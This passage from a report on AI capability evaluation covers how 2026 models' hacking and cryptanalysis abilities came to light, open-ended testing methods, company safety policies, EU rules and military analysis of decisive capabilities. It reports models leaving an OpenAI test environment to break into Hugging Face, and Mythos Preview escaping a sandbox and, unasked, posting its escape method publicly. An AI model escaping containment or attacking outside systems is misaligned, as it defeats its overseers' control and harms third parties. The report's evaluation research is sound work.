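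No one can be sure that the companies were the first to find these weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service that had already found them would keep quiet and go on reading the traffic. According to the joint statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Two companies also reached results of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that the ability does not depend on something only one developer knows.

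The new benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, may not have covered these weaknesses. Its tasks on public-key methods, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, come from recent competitions for quantum-resistant designs, and none test the older methods those designs are meant to replace. If the December weaknesses are in the older methods, a model could have scored zero on the benchmark and still have found them.

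Discovering a weakness early also does not undo all the damage. Fluri and colleagues note that breaking a cipher can expose past communications as well as future ones. Someone who recorded encrypted messages in 2025 could read them after learning of the weakness, even if every sender had moved to the new standards by then.

The week of warnings also showed how hard it is to convey the importance of a discovery while keeping its substance secret. Before the joint statement, rumours spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and one American official said that people did not have to hoard food. Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

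### A test that reached a real company

OpenAI's incident in July was worse. During an internal evaluation of hacking skill, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The evaluation was supposed to measure what the models could do inside the test environment, but OpenAI learned from it that they could also get out and attack a real target.

Anthropic had deliberately tested whether Mythos Preview could escape. A simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher, and it did both. Without being asked, it then posted details of its escape method on several obscure but public websites. An outside tester later found that the model could not escape from a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

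OpenAI probably misjudged how well its models could hack, since it was already measuring hacking and had relied on an environment that the models could leave. But detection was much worse than in the other cases, because the first known demonstration of the ability was also its first use against an outside company, which left no time to prepare.

### When the abilities came to light

| Ability | Earlier testing | Kind of miss | When people found it |
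|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits, April | Extensive | Misjudged level | In testing, before known misuse |
| Attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES, July | Toy ciphers and planted flaws | Partly an unlisted capability | In testing, with no system in use affected |
| Weaknesses in cryptography in use, December | Some, including a new benchmark | Unclear without dates | In testing, before known misuse |
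| Leaving a test environment, July | Tests of hacking and of escape | Probably a misjudged level | As the models broke into another company |

No one forecast the particular ability in any of these cases before a model had it. The closest to a forecast was Anthropic's remark in March that exploit writing would soon catch up, but the model that later confirmed this was already in use inside the company. The tests gave defenders a head start over the general public, but not over the developers' own staff or anyone who might have stolen the models.

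The most important evidence came from people trying to do something new with a model after the standard tests had stopped being informative. Researchers used it to search real programs for unknown flaws and asked it for a better attack on AES than experts had managed. Anthropic employs computer security specialists, and they looked at software and then at the ciphers inside it, so they probably would not have noticed if the same model had been equally good at planning a naval blockade.

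These cases can't show how often testing succeeds. Military history overrepresents failures because wars expose the capabilities that armed forces misjudged. The public record of AI in 2026 overrepresents successes because it omits abilities that nobody has discovered. If the year's models had ten new abilities of this importance and testers found three, the record would look the same as if there had been only three.

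## Tests that search for capabilities nobody listed

Open-ended testing looks for whatever a model can do instead of scoring it on a fixed list of tasks. A developer can invite experts from many fields to explore the model, have another model invent tasks for it, give it unsolved problems, or keep testing it during training and after release. Each of these methods can find abilities that a fixed list would miss, but there is little evidence on how often any of them would find one as important as codebreaking.

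### Experts who explore freely

Since 2022, OpenAI has brought in outsiders to probe its models before release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. OpenAI's staff choose the areas to test, such as natural science, law or cybersecurity, partly based on where they expect the model to have improved. They recruit people who know those areas, decide which version of the model to give them, and write instructions. For exploratory sessions, the instructions are loose enough that testers can try what they like.

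Testing an early version of a model without safety training can reveal new abilities before refusals hide them. But such a version is harder to use, and the findings may be out of date by the time the finished model comes out.

Testers record each finding in a set format, usually with the prompt, the model's answer, the subject area, a risk level and their reasons for that level. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers the finding and, if none does, decide whether to write one. They can also turn the finding into a repeatable test. When outsiders found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on their prompts. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or safely rewrote any that broke OpenAI's rules.

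Some findings concerned abilities that OpenAI had not set out to measure. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI built a test for that too. These are modest discoveries, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

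Turning a finding into a threat model takes several kinds of expertise as well as a repeatable test. Suppose a meteorologist notices that a model can work out the positions of ships from commercial weather data. The meteorologist can judge how accurate the positions are, but probably not what a navy would do with them. A naval officer can explain that, and someone who buys such data can say whether a foreign navy could get it in time. The developer needs all of this to write down who could cause harm and by what steps, and to decide how accurate the model would have to be before it needs stronger safeguards.

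This kind of testing is expensive, and what it finds depends on whom the company invites. A developer that invites biologists and programmers will mostly learn what the model can do in biology and programming, much as the intelligence services Mahnken studied recognised innovation best in fields their own forces were exploring. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that testers will need more and more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and that a session can produce information that would help someone misuse the model. For example, an officer who discovered that a model could locate submarines would still have that knowledge after the session ended.

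### Models that invent tasks for other models

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a model, called the scientist, to explore the capabilities of the model under test, called the subject, by inventing tasks for it. The same model can fill both roles.

The method keeps an archive of tasks, which at the start contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round it works as follows:

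1. The scientist reads a random sample of the archive and proposes a new family of tasks, written as a short program with instructions and a way of scoring answers.
2. It checks its own program for errors, sees how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
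4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. Code scores the answers if there is one right answer, and otherwise a model does.
5. The tasks enter the archive, labelled as a capability if the subject solves them consistently or a failure if it consistently does not.

At the end, a clustering algorithm groups similar tasks. The scientist then describes what each group has in common and writes a report on the most surprising results.

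With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups. These included a logic puzzle with 17 clues that GPT-4o solved and a sequence of three sums that it got wrong. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist and GPT-4o the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Claude covered most of what GPT-4o had proposed and added stranger tasks, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Each task cost about $0.10, so 5,000 rounds would cost about $500 even if every rejected proposal cost the same.

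Lu and colleagues had people recruited online check GPT-4o's tasks. The participants considered 92.2% of them clear and valid. Automated scoring agreed with them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86. An F1 score combines two rates. For example, it would be 0.86 if people agreed with 82% of the answers the automated judge passed, and the judge passed 90% of the answers that people considered correct. The judge was slightly too generous. Agreement fell on the tasks that participants rated very difficult, which is a serious weakness because a decisive ability would probably show up on very difficult tasks. (The participants may also have been wrong about some of those.)

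The search is also limited to tasks the scientist can think of. Repeated runs with the same scientist produced similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is reliable, but it also means that another run will probably leave the same gaps. Changing the scientist helped much more than rerunning it, so they recommend using several, though models trained on similar text may share blind spots. A scientist also can't easily write the scoring program for a problem it doesn't understand.

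The published experiments used models from 2024 and short written exchanges, without tools or long projects. Mythos Preview's attack on AES took about a billion tokens and a week of work, so a search that spends ten cents on each task could not have found it. A follow-up, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), also prompts the scientist to invent tasks that separate models with different levels of expertise. This is a sensible change because a task that only the newest model can do is a better clue to a new ability than one every model can do.

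For now, automated discovery looks most useful as an inexpensive first pass that helps human experts decide where to look. Lu and colleagues likewise recommend adding it to existing tests rather than replacing them.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved questions can't saturate until models have solved all of them, and a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has written down. *UQ* (2025) builds a benchmark from such questions. Some "unsolved" questions have answers in papers few people have read, so testers need to search the literature before crediting a model with a discovery.

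When a model solves a problem that people had tried and failed to solve, as in the attacks on HAWK and AES, the result is very informative, but a failure means little because people failed too. Unsolved problems can therefore show that a model has passed the best human level, but they reveal almost nothing about a model somewhat below it, which could still be dangerous.

Checking the answers takes the most work. Two researchers needed nearly a month to trust the AES result. Suppose a model offers answers to 200 open problems and 5% of them are right. At two weeks each, checking them all would take 400 weeks of expert time. If an automated screen passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, 28 answers remain, nine of them right, and checking those takes 56 weeks. The screen rejects one of the ten right answers. These rates are invented, and a real screen might do much worse,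 because automated judgments match human judgments least on the hardest tasks.

The method also works better in fields where people can check an answer without putting it to use. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language or run an attack on a cipher, but only fighting can verify a plan for a naval blockade, because war games are an imperfect substitute. Developers who rely on unsolved problems will therefore detect superhuman ability in mathematics sooner than in strategy, where they may not detect it at all.

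Some problems have answers that are secret rather than unknown. A navy knows where its own submarines are, so it could ask a model to find them from public data and check the result the same day. Developers could not run this test alone, and a navy would have to trust the people who ran it. Someone must also think of the question first. Unsolved problems come from lists written by people in a field, so they are more useful for correcting a misjudged level of a known capability than for finding an unlisted one.

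### Testing during training and after release

A developer that tests only the finished model may learn of an ability months after the model acquired it. Testing at intervals during training shortens the delay. If an ability is equally likely to appear at any time and the tests always detect it, testing every eight weeks finds it an average of four weeks after it appears, and testing every two weeks reduces the average to one week.

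More frequent testing will still miss unlisted capabilities unless the tests cover a very wide range of tasks, as a large archive of invented tasks would. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks invented for GPT-4o, unchanged, to a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, which let them compare the two models on each group of tasks. A developer could give the same tasks to successive versions of one model and look for sudden jumps in score on individual tasks. The developer would need a strict standard for what counts as a jump. If chance alone produced an apparent jump on 5% of tasks, there would be about 67 false alarms each time. If it did so on one task in 1,000, there would be about one.

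After release, users try far more things than any team of testers could. If an ability shows up in one conversation in a million, a team that holds 5,000 test conversations has a 0.5% chance of seeing it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten examples in that time. But someone has to recognise the ability and report it. Amateurs often post surprising tricks online, but a navy would keep a covert capability to itself. Reports from real use also arrive after other people already have the model, although a developer can get some of the benefit earlier by collecting reports from its own staff.

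Outsiders know little about how developers handle such reports, even for widely recognized dangers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release. There is no reason to expect better information about dangers that nobody tracks.

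### What the companies promise

Companies' published safety policies contain very little about searching for unknown dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. One criterion is whether the policy commits the company to open-ended testing for unknown risks. Amazon scored 10% on it, G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each, and the other nine scored zero.

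The table adds two related items, on spotting new risks after release and on how often the company promises to evaluate its models.

| Company | Identifying unknown risks | New risks after release | Evaluation frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 10% |
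| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The differences in the first column are tiny. On this scale, 10% means that a policy barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 mention that open-ended testing might bring new risks to light, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". G42 and NVIDIA end up with 7% because the item gives a weight of 70% to a company's own testing, on which they scored 10%, and 30% to testing by outsiders, on which they scored zero. (SaferAI helped G42 to write its policy, though G42 hardly benefited from this here.)

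Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what their policies promise, not on what they do. OpenAI got zero although Ahmad and colleagues describe open-ended sessions that it has held, and Anthropic got zero although it published research on open-ended testing in 2022. A company that scored zero may therefore still look for unknown dangers, but it could stop without breaking its policy. Anthropic's score is also for a policy from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026.

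The study also found that no company scored above 10% on having a way to incorporate testers' findings into its threat models. A company might hold excellent exploratory sessions and still leave its list of dangers unchanged.

### What European rules require

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code comes closer than any company's policy to requiring a search for unlisted capabilities. Developers who sign it agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

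However, this duty applies only to risks a developer has already identified. A company that has identified cyberattacks as a risk has to explore freely what its model can do in a cyberattack, but it does not have to look for other capabilities.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks, namely loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company then adds others from five broad types, including risks to public security. When choosing them, it must consider what it has learned from monitoring released models, from serious incidents and from near misses. An unlisted capability could be added this way, but mostly after something had already gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, so a capability that changed the naval balance between two countries outside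 Europe might not count.

Signatories also run lighter evaluations at set points, which they can define by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. After release, they collect information through methods such as user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and monitoring public forums. They also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders who can choose their own questions are probably the code's best protection against what a developer overlooks.

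The people who led the drafting saw a gap on the government side too. They wrote in their statement on the final text that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the EU AI Office, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it.

The main change in 2026 was that the AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require corrective measures. In serious cases, it can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It made its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and about signs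 that new models are harder to monitor.

These powers let officials check more of what companies tell them. An open letter that Uuk summarises argues that officials need to do so because the most demanding duties still rest on the companies' own declarations. Officials could also use their access to run a wider search, which would be more useful for finding unlisted capabilities than simply repeating the developer's tests.

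### Dividing 1,000 expert hours

Testing unlisted fields leaves less time to test for dangers that everyone agrees on. A worked example, using only illustrative numbers, gives an idea of the trade-off.

A developer with 1,000 hours of expert time to test a new model might give 150 hours to each of four listed domains and 300 to unlisted fields, and keep 100 in reserve. Each listed domain would then get 40% fewer hours than if the developer had split all 1,000 hours among the four. If the number of independent attempts per domain falls in proportion, from 300 to 180, the upper bound on the success rate when no attempt succeeds rises modestly, from 1% to about 1.7%.

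The developer also has to decide how widely to spread the 300 hours. Suppose the model has one important unlisted ability, which is equally likely to belong to any of 60 fields. A specialist needs three hours to get used to the model. Each hour after that has a 10% chance of exposing the ability if the specialist works in the right field. The best choice is close to 30 fields at ten hours each, which gives a 26% chance of finding the ability, compared with 19% for 60 fields at five hours each and 21% for 15 fields at 20 hours each. The chance changes only slightly with somewhat more or fewer than 30 fields, so the developer doesn't need to know these rates precisely.

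The developer could choose half of the 30 fields because they seem dangerous and pick the other half at random from a list of occupations. The random half is the only part of the plan that doesn't depend on someone's idea of where the danger is, so it is useful even though it looks wasteful.

The plan also needs a definition of surprise. Before testing, each specialist lists five tasks they think the model has less than a 10% chance of doing. A success on one of them counts as a surprise only if the specialist can name someone who could use that ability to do serious harm or gain a large advantage. The second condition matters because 30 specialists would list 150 tasks, and even if their estimates were perfect, the model might succeed at as many as 15.

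A fixed rule then sets how many hours go to following up a surprising result. A second specialist spends ten hours trying to reproduce it. If the specialist can't, the follow-up ends. Otherwise, the developer spends 40 more hours finding the limits of the ability and writing a threat model. The hours come first from the reserve, then from whichever listed domain has produced the fewest new findings, but no listed domain may fall below 100 hours.

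| Hours spent on | At the start | One confirmed surprise | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed domains | 600 | 600 | 550 | 400 |
| Searching unlisted fields | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Following up surprises | 0 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Reserve | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A seventh confirmed surprise would exhaust the plan and should probably delay the release, because a developer does not understand its model well if the model has surprised specialists in seven fields. The rule also stops a manager from deciding, after an awkward finding, that there is no time to follow it up.

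### When to stop, and what counts as passing

Developers and regulators reasonably object that an open-ended search can always continue and that finding nothing does not amount to a pass, whereas a fixed test ends and produces a score they can compare with a threshold.

The search will not run out of new things to find. About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, compared with an average of about 27% over the whole run. A developer who waited for the discoveries to stop would never release a model, so the developer has to set a budget in advance, perhaps with an extension if the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new is still high at the end. The choice of budget is arbitrary, as is the choice to stop a fixed test after 300 attempts instead of 3,000.

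Whether outsiders can see the choice matters more. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For an open-ended search, a company could publish the hours it spent, the fields it covered, its definition of a surprise and the number of surprises it did not follow up.

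A regulator could then pass or fail how the developer conducts the search, for instance by requiring the developer to spend a minimum number of hours, let outsiders control half of the fields, and respond in writing to every confirmed surprise. Companies could meet such a rule with bored testers and easy fields, so it would work only if somebody checked the quality of the search. The model itself can still pass or fail later, because a confirmed surprise leads to a threat model, a threshold and an ordinary test.

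Researchers could check the quality of a search by training a model to have ten unusual skills, telling the testers nothing about them and counting how many they discover. This is a positive control for the whole search rather than for one ability. If the testers found six of the ten, their true detection rate would plausibly lie anywhere from 26% to 88%, so a useful estimate would take more than ten skills. Planted skills may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers can only plant skills they can imagine.

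The objection is strongest against anyone who treats a search that finds nothing as proof of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an important unlisted ability. If a search with the example's 26% chance of detection finds nothing, the regulator should lower that estimate only to about 7.6%. Even if the search had an 80% chance of detection, the estimate would fall only to about 2.2%, which is still high for an ability that could decide a war.

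## Judging whether a capability would be decisive

If an open-ended search finds that a model can locate warships from weather data, the developer still doesn't know whether this ability could win a war. Military analysts have long tried to predict who will win wars from what each side owns, with poor results. Their mistakes suggest what else a developer would need to find out.

### How well strength predicts victory

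In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle checked how often the stronger side had won wars between states since 1900. The side with the larger population won about half the time, and so did the side with more soldiers. The side with the larger economy won most often, but still only about six wars in ten. The side with more modern weapons won about half of the wars in which Biddle could compare the two sides' weapons.

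In the wars these figures cover, knowing who had the better weapons was little help in picking the winner. That doesn't show that strength is irrelevant. The samples are small, and eight wins in 16 wars, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 25% to 75%. States that expect to lose badly also tend to give way without fighting, so the most lopsided contests seldom become wars.

Biddle argues that results depend on how armies use their forces. By 1918 firepower had made it suicidal to cross open ground in large groups, and armies had developed methods that Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers spread out and move between patches of cover in small groups while their artillery forces the defenders to take cover. Defenders hide, arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves to meet a breakthrough. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

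Biddle examined battles in which the usual measures of military strength predicted the wrong result. In March 1918 German troops with hardly any tanks broke through the British lines, partly because the British had put too many men near the front. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after a huge air bombardment. The tanks advanced with little infantry against a deep German defence, and the attack stopped after about seven miles, with several hundred tanks lost.

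Biddle also simulated a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. When the simulated Iraqis avoided mistakes the real ones had made, such as preparing their positions badly, American losses rose steeply even though the Americans kept all their superior equipment. He concluded that better weapons do severe damage to an army that makes mistakes and much less to one that makes few. If the same is true of AI, a capability could be decisive against one rival but only damaging to another that appears equally strong.

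Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, asked in 2005 whether Biddle had a theory of battles rather than of wars, since a side can win most of the battles and still lose the war. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested Biddle's theory on new data in 2012 and found that armies using the modern system tended to win.

Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that resources had predicted winners poorly partly because they were measured badly. China had a larger economy than Britain in the 1840s but far more people to feed, and it lost the Opium War. Beckley multiplied each country's output by its output per person, and this predicted winners better than output alone. So a better measure of resources can recover some of the predictive power that Biddle found missing, but no one has yet found such a measure for AI.

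### Why analysts misjudged the war in Ukraine

In February 2022, many Western analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within days or weeks. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours. In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (CSIS, 2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien examined the published assessments.

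"The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure" found that analysts had greatly overrated Russia and underrated Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. They had counted modernised Russian equipment and studied Russian doctrine, but paid much less attention to corruption, supply and the quality of the troops. Few of them knew Ukraine well, and they said little about how its army had changed since 2014 or how hard its people would fight. They also belonged to a small community whose members relied on one another's work.

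The raw information was often good. American intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, and nobody was badly wrong about how many tanks Russia had. According to a 2022 study by RUSI, a London think tank, Russian troops north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one at first but still failed to take the city. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging how much the known facts mattered, and a more exact count of Russian tanks would probably have made the forecasts worse.

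The analysts agreed with one another more than the evidence justified, and they left out half of the contest. These criticisms hold even if the war was close in its first days and a reasonable forecast could have turned out wrong. A developer who judges a model's military importance from its benchmark scores alone would also be leaving out half of the contest.

### Whether AI could produce a "wonder weapon"

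In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND warned the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms people, might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". Mitre's example, quoted more fully in The Washington Times (2025), was a cyberattack that "completely disables a retaliatory cyber strike". Mitre also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

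Even this weapon would fall short of Bostrom's definition, because a country that cannot retaliate through computers may still have missiles.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that AGI would bring real military advantages but that they are easy to overstate. One reason is that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Weisiger adds that even the cleverest attacker has no easy way through a well-prepared defence.

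Weisiger's argument is stronger against better thinking, such as superhuman generalship, than against better information, such as codebreaking or submarine detection would provide. A player who can see the opponent's hand before choosing wins every round, even if the opponent plays at random. An AI that reads an enemy's orders or sees where its forces are would have that kind of advantage.

Weisiger points out that cyberattackers have no reliable way into computers kept off every network. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did reach such computers, probably on USB drives, but that took a long and careful operation against one target. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have kept most known cyber operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally.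 On that view, the weakness of past cyberattacks is only partial evidence about future ones.

The sceptics' best evidence is that militaries find countermeasures to new technologies. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming and simple netting, and Weisiger expects any technology that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. An army with AGI would then keep losing equipment, and how fast its factories could replace the losses would limit how much the AGI helped. Drones became far more important as the war went on, but neither side has yet won with them.

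The organisations that would use AI can also limit its effect. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, was among the senior national security figures interviewed for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). Danzig said that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology, and compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. But ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* describes Danzig as also warning that it is a strategic error to wait for AGI instead of using the "spiky" breakthroughs (very high ability in narrow areas) that AI already offers.

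How much adoption matters depends on the capability. An army that wanted AI to plan its campaigns would have to retrain its staff and trust the plans. But a small office could use a model to break a cipher, and the rest of the armed forces would only need to receive the decrypted messages. A sudden advantage therefore seems more plausible in intelligence and cyber operations than on the battlefield.

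The atomic bomb is the best historical candidate for a wonder weapon. pimpale considers the years when only the United States had practical atomic weapons a close analogue to being first with superintelligence, and notes that senior American officers argued for using the lead in a preventive war. The United States never launched one. Its monopoly also did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, partly because the bombs took years to produce in quantity. The United States had only about 13 in 1947, the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, and the monopoly ended in 1949.

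A cyber weapon would not have that constraint, since software costs almost nothing to copy. The sceptics have shown that most imaginable AI advantages would run into countermeasures, slow adoption or nuclear deterrence, but they haven't shown that every one would. The ability to write exploits did appear suddenly in 2026, which supports Mitre on one point, but the events of that year include no example of such an ability deciding a conflict.

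Pruet and colleagues describe one way a small improvement might have a large effect. Military plans can contain traps, which are moves that look good until their consequences appear several decisions later. If a trap closes at the eighth decision, a side that can reliably look only seven decisions ahead walks into it, while a side that can look nine ahead avoids it or sets it. The argument is so far theoretical, and it depends on real wars being predictable enough to make looking nine decisions ahead worthwhile.

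The dispute also has consequences before it is settled. Pruet and colleagues reason that a state has a stronger incentive to attack first if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, whereas it can wait if it expects gradual gains. Even a false alarm about a wonder weapon could therefore be dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) accordingly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures, whether or not a first-mover advantage turns out to exist.

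### Working backwards from effects

Analysts can start with an effect that would change the balance of power, such as a country losing its ability to retaliate, rather than with a model. They can then ask what capabilities someone would need to cause that effect, and consider which to test for.

pimpale proposes to ask the same questions about every route to such an effect. They cover how plausible the route is, how mature its technology is, who could take it, what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, and what would counter it. A biological weapon, for example, needs a laboratory, while a cyber weapon needs only a computer. If a route needs an AI for only a few hours, a rogue employee might be able to take it.

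Pruet and colleagues offer an example that analysts could work through in this way. Three NATO countries and Russia rely for deterrence on missile submarines that are hard to find. Suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, to the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, the last of which should retire in the 2080s. Before that last submarine made its first patrol, undersea sensing would be about fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at its retirement.

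The tenfold figure is a demanding assumption. If half of the work is thinking and computing, which AI speeds up tenfold, and the other half is sea trials and manufacturing, which it doesn't speed up, ten years of work would take five and a half. Work would go 1.8 times as fast, so the decade would bring 18 years of progress. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the decade would bring 53 years of progress. A full century of progress would require AI to speed up all of the work tenfold, including the sea trials.

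Physics can also limit how much a new capability helps. One way to find submarines is to detect the small disturbance that a metal hull makes in the earth's magnetic field. Pruet and colleagues note that AI is showing promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, although no one has confirmed a breakthrough. But the disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a detector 100 times as sensitive would work from only about 4.6 times as far away, even if background noise were no obstacle. If the old range was 500 metres, the new one would be 2.3 kilometres, and covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take about 59,000 detectors instead of 1.3 million.

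Pruet and colleagues do not derive tests. The table outlines how this might be done, and its times are rough guesses.

| What the searcher needs | How to test for it | Possible countermeasure | Time to field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensor materials | Have the model predict laboratory results that nobody has published | Reduce the hull's magnetic signature | Years |
| Picking faint signals out of noise | Give it recordings made near one's own submarines, mixed with empty ones | Decoys and false signals | Months |
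| Combining many sources of data | Ask it to locate one's own submarines and compare with their logs | Change patrol routes, restrict the data | Weeks to months |
| Thousands of sensors in place | Estimate factory output and laying capacity | Find, jam or remove the sensors | Years |
| Fresh positions for every submarine at once | Exercises at sea | More submarines, or missiles on land | Years |

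Only the first three rows are tests of AI. The other two concern factories and fleets, which intelligence services already watch. An attacker who needs new sensors across an ocean must use ships to lay them, which would probably give the submarines' owner years of warning. That warning could shrink to weeks if a model can find submarines in data that satellites and existing sensors already collect. The third row is therefore the most urgent to test, although a breakthrough in materials would attract more attention.

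The last row also shows why testers should record how old each submarine position is, as well as whether the model found the submarine. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres one hour after someone located it, and about 9,200 square kilometres after six hours. A model that found every submarine once a day would be alarming, but it would not yet allow a disarming strike.

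In the dispute over wonder weapons, Weisiger's confidence in nuclear deterrence depends on the technological assumption that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. The tests in the table would show whether that assumption was starting to fail.

Starting from deterrence has had one modest success as a method. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues listed cryptanalysis among four kinds of advance that could upset deterrence, five months before Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and AES. The leading developers' safety policies did not list cryptanalysis separately. It was a fairly easy danger to guess, since governments have known the military value of codebreaking for centuries, but that makes its absence from the policies more striking.

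Working backwards needs less imagination than listing everything a model might do, because there are fewer ways to defeat deterrence than there are abilities. A navy can also test for the effect directly by offering its own submarines as targets to any team using any method, which might expose a route nobody had listed. But someone still has to name the effect. pimpale's list of routes to a decisive advantage ends with "unknown unknowns", for which nobody can derive a precursor. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose advances have often shifted power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was a commercial clock for finding longitude, and it brought distant countries within reach of European navies. An analyst who started from what protected those countries might have looked for improvements in guns before considering clocks.

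### Games in which the opponent responds

A list of countermeasures is only a guess about what a rival would do. In a war game, other people play the rival and look for countermeasures, as they did in the interwar naval games and at the start of Millennium Challenge 2002.

RAND has run hundreds of exercises about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, though most have a different purpose. In the "Infinite Potential" series, as RAND describes it, participants play the senior officials of the US National Security Council. They receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a sign of where AI is heading, and recommend what the government should do. RAND's Rich Girven says the aim is to bring "structured feedback" to a policy field that is still largely speculative, and lists Cyber Surprise as one of the scenarios.

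In a crisis exercise, the organisers write a scenario and the players advise their own government. This can show whether officials would understand a warning and have the means to act on it, but not whether the capability in the scenario would be decisive, because the organisers decided in advance what it could do.

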